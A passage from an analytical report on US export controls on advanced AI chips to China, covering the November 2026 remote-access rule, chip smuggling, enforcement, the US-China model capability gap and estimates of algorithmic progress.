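| October 2023 | Licence, with a stricter limit | Licence | Not covered |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Licence | Licence | Limited only through national allowances |
| January 2026 | H200 class: case-by-case review | Denial presumed | Not covered |
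| May 2026 guidance | No change | Restated the 2023 requirement | Not covered |
| November 2026 | No new exception | Licence still needed | Licence above 12 million TPP |

None of these chip rules treats a model's output as an export. But the November rule covers "indirect" access to computing power, so lawyers may still argue over whether it applies when a large block of chips runs a model solely for one Chinese customer.

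### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) appeared on 16 November and took effect three days later. It is an *interim final rule*, which applies while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS largely kept its earlier view of cloud computing. The rule regulates the shipment of chips to a data centre that will rent them out, not the rental itself.

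An exporter now has to work through these questions:

1. Is the item covered? The rule applies to advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. An American chip still counts after a foreign company has built it into its own server.
2. Where is it going? Besides the countries that already needed one, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries.
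3. Who owns the buyer? A company needs a licence anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
4. Who will use the computing power? The exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with such headquarters or parents. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.
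5. Does an exemption apply? American-owned companies don't need the new licence for the five countries if they meet the reporting requirements, which Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes as monthly. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt from the data-centre requirement.

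The exemption lets an American cloud company in Malaysia import chips without the new country licence, but the company still needs a licence to supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company.

The requirement also applies after the sale. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to Chinese companies, whoever makes that change needs a licence. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so it could still approve many rentals.

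Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that an operator must add up computing power across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one site. The law firm also calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to object if BIS tries to punish them for those rentals.

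The rule also gives factories and packaging plants fewer ways to clear a processor if its designer is in a country to which chip exports require a licence. It finally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

### What a renter can still do

Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s came to about 32 million, so a Chinese company could now rent the same cluster abroad only if the provider had a licence. But 760 chips of the same speed could have finished the V3 run in about five months instead of two, assuming they worked equally efficiently. The threshold therefore still allows serious research and the training of a model like V3, which was close to the frontier in 2024. But a rental under the threshold is no substitute for the data centres that today's frontier developers use, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

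The exemption for recommendation systems could be harder to enforce than the threshold. Online retailers and social media companies use powerful AI chips to choose what each customer sees, and the same chips can train a language model at night. An official would need the operator's records or other inside access to detect the training.

The new requirement also does not seem to reach a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States, because it applies only to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within those countries. American officials can at least question a domestic cloud company directly, but the omission is odd in a rule meant to stop Chinese developers from renting chips they can't buy. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in early December, would write control of remote access into the export statute.

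### How many restricted chips reached China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they inferred the total from indirect evidence, such as news reports about individual sellers. Even the low figure would be enough for almost five clusters like DeepSeek's, and the median would be enough for nearly seventy.

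A newer estimate is much higher. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. They base the figure on data from their employer, SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks the chip industry. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million of them. The number of chips is probably lower, because newer chips each use more power, though they also do more work.

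The two estimates could both be right, since the earlier one covers a single year and smuggling may have grown a great deal since then. The difference still matters for policy, because 140,000 chips a year would be a nuisance to American officials, while 1.2 million would give Chinese developers nearly as much computing power as the largest known AI data centre, though spread over many sites.

Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. The increase suggests that smugglers can't meet demand, but it doesn't show how much they deliver, because either a fall in supply or a rise in demand from Chinese companies could have caused it.

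Sales to a suspected middleman are easier to measure, but they don't show how many chips were diverted, since some or all may have stayed where the buyer said they would. The figures in the Megaspeed case have this weakness.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. American officials suspect it of passing chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information reported in a headline that her ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in a statement on 15 November that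 it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was facing questions from Congress by 4 December, according to Nanos and colleagues. The Megaspeed case also exposed a disagreement inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats have since asked for records of the investigation.

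The dispute affected the November rule too. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This matters because BIS must now decide licence applications under a rule that its own department apparently did not want to write.

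Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the new rule would affect China much more than blacklisting one company. She is probably right, because another middleman can take over a blacklisted one's business, while the rule applies to every data centre that serves Chinese customers.

### Who enforces the rules

BIS is a small agency for the size of the trade it supervises. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to cover every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Megaspeed's reported deals with Nvidia were worth about sixty times as much. BIS's export control officers check in person whether goods are where the buyer claims. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that the agency had one such officer for all of Southeast Asia. Four of the five countries in the November rule are in that region.

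The workload is also growing. BIS expected the H200 exception to add about 100 licence applications a year, each with supply figures, test results and lists of remote users to check. The November rule adds licences for five countries and for data centres worldwide. A larger staff would help, but officials also need information that only sellers and data centres have, such as who is renting which chips.

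For that reason much of the enforcement falls to the industry. According to Downing, Nvidia was demanding even before the November rule that its cloud partners keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. Chip sellers have since gone further. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report of 26 November that sellers were refusing to supply specialist AI cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms. This is stricter than the law, which permits small rentals without a licence. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next chips may fear losing them more than it fears BIS enforcement. But sellers earn money from the buyers they are supposed to question, and they may become less careful once Congress stops watching.

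Washington also wants other governments to help prevent evasion, and under the November rule, countries that tolerate it could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reported that Singapore's government was discussing the details with American officials and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. Threats may get more cooperation from Singapore, which has a reputation to protect, than from a country that mainly wants the investment.

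Trade negotiations can weaken enforcement even when BIS has the staff and the information. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder for listed firms to buy through subsidiaries. Six weeks later the government suspended the rule for a year. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that China agreed in return to suspend its new export controls on rare earths. The rule's suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027.

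## How far the chip controls have slowed Chinese developers

American officials want the controls to slow Chinese developers, so their success depends on how good Chinese AI would be without them. Suppose the best Chinese models are seven months behind the best American ones. If they would have been only four months behind under free trade in chips, the controls have added three months. If they would have been nine months behind, because engineers with plenty of chips would have had less reason to use them efficiently, the controls have narrowed the gap by two months. Today's gap is seven months in both cases, so measuring it can't show whether the controls have worked.

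Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls, and no other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison. Much else has changed since October 2022. Beijing has spent heavily on chipmaking, Chinese companies have learned from American research and American models, and smugglers and foreign data centres have made up for some of the missing chips. American AI would also have developed differently without the controls, because chips sold to China might have left fewer for American companies.

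### The gap in months

Most estimates measure how long ago the best American models were as good as a new Chinese model. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score and accounts for how hard each test is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses its own set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that models with downloadable weights took to match the scores of earlier proprietary ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) applied two indexes to Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026.

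| Measure | Chinese model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best models from 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| US government tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
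| Days to match an earlier proprietary score | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

The two figures for Kimi K3 differ by at least about three months. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, where K3 is strong. K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on the difficult mathematics problems of FrontierMath. The ECI figure is probably the better guide to general ability, even though scaling01 had to calculate it from early results.

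Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was therefore exaggerated. K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that K3 did much worse at hacking, though CAISI based its hacking estimate on a single test with 41 tasks.

Gaps in points or percentages are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a 2.7 percent difference between the top American and Chinese models, but a few percent can be a month's progress on one test and a year's on another. Point gaps also go out of date quickly. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that it would cut the gap between the best downloadable and proprietary models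 from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, probably because American companies had since released stronger models.

The gap seems to have narrowed since early 2025. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put downloadable models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging several years of models by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its time. Once every good model scores near the maximum on an old test, they all look equally capable.

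These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. In scaling01's view, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models when K3 appeared, so the real gap was wider.

A lag can also have causes other than a lack of chips. Raschka found that Amazon's downloadable model Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though no export rule keeps chips from Amazon.

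### How much computing power China has

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) places about 75 percent of the computing power in its sample in the United States and 15 percent in China. But the sample covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons to hide what they have. A chip's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in the development of Kimi K3.

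The multiplicative model gives a rough estimate of how far a chip shortage sets a country back. If effective compute grows tenfold a year in both countries, the one with a fifth of the other's chips is about eight months behind (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7 years). CAISI found a similar lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the recent figures for Kimi are shorter.

The controls can explain only part of those eight months, because American companies would probably have bought more chips anyway. If the controls have halved China's computing power, they have added about 3.6 months to the gap, or about seven if they have cut it by three quarters. This calculation assumes Chinese and American algorithms are equally good and ignores distillation, so it shows only the likely scale of the effect.

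### Chinese chip production

Huawei designs the Ascend series, the best-known Chinese AI chips, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures them. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes with older equipment. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error, which lowers the *yield*, the share of chips that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's newest AI chips had risen to nearly 40 percent, from about 20 percent a year earlier.

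In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Huawei's best chip at the time, the 910C, had roughly four fifths of an H100's arithmetic speed, so 200,000 of them would have matched about 160,000 H100s. That is not much more than the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. Kessler had a reason to give a low number because he was defending the controls. The Financial Times had reported that Huawei planned to make 400,000, most of them an older and slower model.

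Huawei also had a large supply of processors from Taiwan. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into a finished chip, for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. Each 910C contains two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. Some of China's chip output in 2025 therefore resulted from weak enforcement rather than progress at SMIC.

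By late 2025 memory looked like the tighter limit. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei had relied on stacks made in South Korea before the American rule of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. That would supply only 250,000 chips like the 910C, however many processors SMIC made.

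### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Chinese developers have complained for years about a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In a December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than its competitors' because it had been trained with less computation. An executive may exaggerate a shortage to get subsidies or weaker American rules, but a company gains little by admitting such a weakness in a technical report.

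The most specific account, of Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November based on anonymous sources. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One source partly attributed the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same source said the new American limits on overseas computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

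On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models with two to three trillion.

Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. If it loses all its overseas computing power, it expects that gap to grow to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 to about the middle of 2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives further details from the Reuters report. Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented computers abroad. It has been looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed its work, so it has begun to distil Google's and Meta's models. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses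 Chinese chips.

| Delay | Status in late November | Cause the sources gave |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | Had happened | Partly the safeguards against distillation |
| Moonshot's development work slows | Had happened | Safeguards against distillation |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Forecast | New limits on overseas computing |
| Moonshot's release interval doubles or more | Forecast, if overseas access ends entirely | New limits on overseas computing |

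The sources attributed past delays to blocked distillation and expected the new chip rule to cause future ones. That rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because the rule had been in force for only one week and data centres already serving Chinese customers still had time to get licences. Older chip shortages may have contributed, since the source called the safeguards only part of the cause.

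Moonshot's estimate is also a worst case, because the rule still allows small rentals and BIS may license larger ones. But there are early signs that Chinese companies are losing access. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent within a few weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19.

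Distillation and chips partly replace each other, so their effects on Chinese developers' progress are hard to separate precisely. A developer that can't use a stronger model's answers has to produce more of its own training material and run more experiments, both of which take computing power. Losing both distillation and chips therefore probably hurts a developer more than the sum of losing each alone.

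Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest to a test of blocking distillation alone, because Moonshot released it after American companies had strengthened their safeguards but before the new limits on renting chips. 佘 reasonably argues that it disproves the claim that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation. But K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, so Moonshot may have improved an existing model rather than trained a new one.

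Z.ai and Moonshot may soon provide a better comparison. Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres than Z.ai does, so the chip rule should delay it more. If both companies fall behind by the same amount, blocked distillation is the more likely explanation.

### Do the controls backfire?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. Nvidia obviously wants those sales back, but many people with nothing to sell make the same argument. It has three premises:

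1. A shortage of chips makes Chinese developers more efficient than they would otherwise be.
2. Their efficiency closes the gap with American developers.
3. Customers whom Nvidia can't serve pay for a Chinese chip industry that will eventually replace it.

The chip shortage explains only part of DeepSeek's efficiency, although DeepSeek is the usual example of shortage making developers more efficient. Its engineers worked around the slow connections between H800 chips, which were slow only because of the American rules. But its most valuable savings, such as using a small part of the model for each token, would have been worth having with any number of chips. American companies also save a great deal of money when training gets cheaper. V3 is also a poor test of strict controls, because it was trained on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s.

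Even large gains in efficiency don't necessarily close the gap. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could use them on bigger clusters. To catch up through efficiency, Chinese companies would have to consistently find improvements faster than American ones, keep them secret, or find ones that help mainly on small clusters. The trends are ambiguous. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI the trend lines never cross. Moonshot had been gaining about 14 ECI points a year and Z.ai 16, compared with 14 for OpenAI and at least 18 for Anthropic. The two Chinese companies were therefore keeping pace with OpenAI but falling further behind Anthropic.

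The claim about the Chinese chip industry is more convincing. Huawei now has demanding customers who would have preferred Nvidia. When DeepSeek adapts its models to Ascend chips, its engineers find faults and write software that later customers can use. This work apparently delayed V4 by months, but DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Ascend chips, which suggests it learned from the experience.

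Beijing would have supported Huawei even without the American controls. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. Demand for Chinese chips also doesn't give Chinese factories access to the machines and memory they lack.

Chris McGuire, a former American official who favours the controls, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's chip output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. Huawei would make more and better chips each year, but Nvidia would grow faster. If that forecast is roughly right, the damage from the controls backfiring would come in the 2030s, when Chinese chipmakers could be good enough for Washington to lose all influence over them. Whether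 that damage matters depends on how important the years before it turn out to be.

### Do the controls work with a delay?

Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese developers have so far relied on chips they already had and on gaps in the rules, above all the freedom to rent chips abroad. But the world's computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a 10 percent share shrinks to 0.3 percent in three years unless its owner buys more chips. On this view, the shortage becomes severe only after officials close the gaps, and Moonshot's warning about Kimi K4 is an early sign of it.

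The arithmetic is sound, but the argument holds only if officials close the gaps faster than Chinese buyers find new ones. The record since 2022 gives little reason to expect that, because smuggling has continued and the US government has itself opened the way to H200 sales. Nearly four years after the first controls, Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than most earlier Chinese models had.

A claim that the effect will arrive later also needs a date, or no evidence could count against it. The release date of Kimi K4 is one possible test. If Moonshot releases a much stronger K4 around January 2027, six months after K3, the new rule will have had little effect by then. A mid-2027 release would fit the claim, provided that Moonshot had lost its overseas chips and that blocked distillation couldn't explain the delay equally well.

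For now, it seems most likely that the controls have delayed the best Chinese developers by a few months. The developers' complaints and their efforts to rent and smuggle chips suggest that the controls have had some effect, but a delay of several years is hard to reconcile with a gap that was under half a year in July 2026.

### Training models and serving users

The controls may have a larger effect on how many people and businesses can use Chinese AI. A developer trains a model once but needs computing power every time somebody uses it. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running the finished model. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so processing about 44 trillion tokens for users would take as much arithmetic as training it did. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day,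 according to Cloutier and colleagues. If all of those tokens went through a model like V3, Fireworks would do the equivalent of V3's training run nearly every day. The actual amount of arithmetic would be lower because providers can reuse earlier calculations when prompts repeat.

Chinese chips are better suited to serving users than to training. Serving doesn't require thousands of chips to work together on one calculation, so a company can spread requests over many small groups of slower processors and keep its Nvidia chips for training. But serving still needs a lot of fast memory, and China's production of it is weak. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, which is all the memory of 35 H100s, and answering requests takes more.

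A shortage of chips for serving users can also slow development of the next model. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Even a Chinese company with enough chips for one large training run may therefore have to choose between serving customers and running the experiments that come before the training run.

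Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro's weights online on 4 November, so a company in Europe or the United States can run the model on its own Nvidia hardware. The chip shortage inside China does little to limit that use, although Moonshot may earn less from it than from customers who pay for its own service.

The number of chips would matter most in a direct conflict. As scaling01 points out, two countries with equally good models are not equally strong if one has a million of Nvidia's latest chips and the other has only older ones. The better-equipped country could run more copies of its model at once and get faster answers from each, which would help it search an enemy's software for weaknesses, for example.

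## Algorithms: what they are worth and whether they can be kept secret

A country short of chips can do more with each one if it has better algorithms. Its researchers can invent them, read about them in published papers or obtain them from a rival that wants to keep them secret. Keeping a method secret is worthwhile only if the method makes a large difference, the other side wouldn't soon find it alone, and the secrecy doesn't slow the owner's own research too much.

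*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The report covers methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it more cheaply, but not datasets, finished models or anything already public.

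An insight is different from the code that puts it into practice. An engineer who understands the idea behind a mixture of experts can write new code for a different kind of chip, though making it work well takes much longer. Code copied without that understanding may depend on the owner's hardware, and the person who copied it may not know which parts matter.

Once a published paper describes an insight, its owner can protect only what the paper omits, such as exact settings and failed experiments. A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. A thief who has these can apply the method to every later model. RAND gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method that researchers published in 2017. Anyone who had stolen it earlier would not have gained a model, but could have made all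 their own language models more useful.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a reduction of a little under threefold a year.

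Ho's later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, has a central estimate of sixfold. It gets there in four steps:

1. Combine 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model.
2. Assume that a model's score equals k × ln(compute) + b. Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms.
3. Estimate k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes, so compute should explain most of the difference in their scores. The average k is 0.168.
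4. Subtract the contribution of compute from the scores of frontier models. What remains, b, rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The result is very sensitive to k. With the same annual rise in b, a k of 0.20 would give 4.4-fold progress and a k of 0.12 would give 12-fold. Each Llama family had only four models, so Ho and colleagues could not estimate k precisely. Their full range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Their central estimate rose to 9-fold when they followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

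The 60-fold figure at the top of the range in Barnett's *The Closing Window* comes from his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute. Despite the title, the median across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and the author expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

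Catch-up progress is the measure that matters to a developer behind the frontier, but it probably overstates what better methods contribute. A small recent model may score well because its developer trained it on questions like those in the tests, or on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. Newer models also tend to use more compute for reasoning when they answer, which a comparison of training compute doesn't count.

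A direct experiment gives a much lower figure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used about 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/300,000 of the number used for DeepSeek-V3, and they had no access to leading companies' secret methods.

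| Estimate | Progress per year | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | About 1.9-fold | Small models, public methods and data |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | About 3-fold | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Frontier models' test scores |
| The same paper, best algorithms | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | Models with the highest b at each date |
| MIRI | 16-fold median | Compute needed to catch up |

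Some estimates of algorithmic progress agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that fall between threefold and fourfold a year, but one concerns training, one is based on the price of running models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The estimates also differ because some of the most valuable methods, such as the Transformer, help more at larger scale. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of research by Gundlach and colleagues, methods whose gains didn't depend on scale accounted for less than a tenth of the total improvement the researchers projected for frontier models in 2025. Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may therefore appear only as clusters grow.

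Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to explain the measurement problem. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. But if the company tests the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones need just 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a 2.5-fold gain. A rival whose clusters have stopped growing should expect a gain closer to 2.5-fold.

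For China's leading developers, it seems reasonable to assume that the compute needed for a given result falls between threefold and tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also puts the yearly fall at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, but says that much of it may come from better data. A new way to filter web pages may therefore be more worth protecting than a new network design. RAND counts such filtering methods as insights, although it excludes the datasets themselves.

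### What Anthropic revealed in December 2026

AI companies rarely say how much compute they use, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a partial account on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

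Kaplan's "dominated" is stronger than the published estimates can confirm. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, or a little over half. The estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so their share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths. The blog post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 or 80 percent. Kaplan has seen Anthropic's training records, so his statement deserves more weight than these estimates, at least for Anthropic.

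The disclosure may also mean the outside estimates are too low. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If researchers assume too much compute for recent models, they credit chips with gains that came from algorithms. Anthropic may have an incentive to exaggerate its efficiency, but McCandlish was also arguing for a lower regulatory threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

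Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the standard estimate of six per active parameter for each token. A run of 10²⁶ is 30 times larger, but 30,000 H100s could finish it in a little over three months at 40 percent efficiency. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 could do it in about three weeks if they were as fast as H100s and sat in one place. So Chinese companies could probably manage a final training run of this size. They may lack the knowledge of how to get so much from it, and the compute for the many experiments that produce such knowledge. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

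Some of the gains came after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Studies of pretraining alone miss this kind of progress.

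### Do chip controls slow algorithmic research too?

Researchers test new methods on chips, so a country that withholds chips might also slow a rival's search for better algorithms. Barnett (2025) examined this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of the models. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the compute for all the paper's experiments, and noted how much hardware the researchers had used.

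Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The researchers who introduced the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips from 2016. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no total computation because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check with short tests. Some of these tests still needed a lot of hardware at once. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

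Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had never had more hardware than eight H100s. The result was similar when he limited total operations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for current research.

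That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The count gives every innovation equal weight, so the half that fit under the limit could account for most of the gains or for very few. It also includes only the experiments in the original papers, as Barnett acknowledges, and leaves out failed ideas and later full-scale tests. A laboratory that tries twenty ideas for each one it publishes needs far more compute than the successful paper reports. But researchers with few chips would probably design smaller experiments and stop bad ones earlier.

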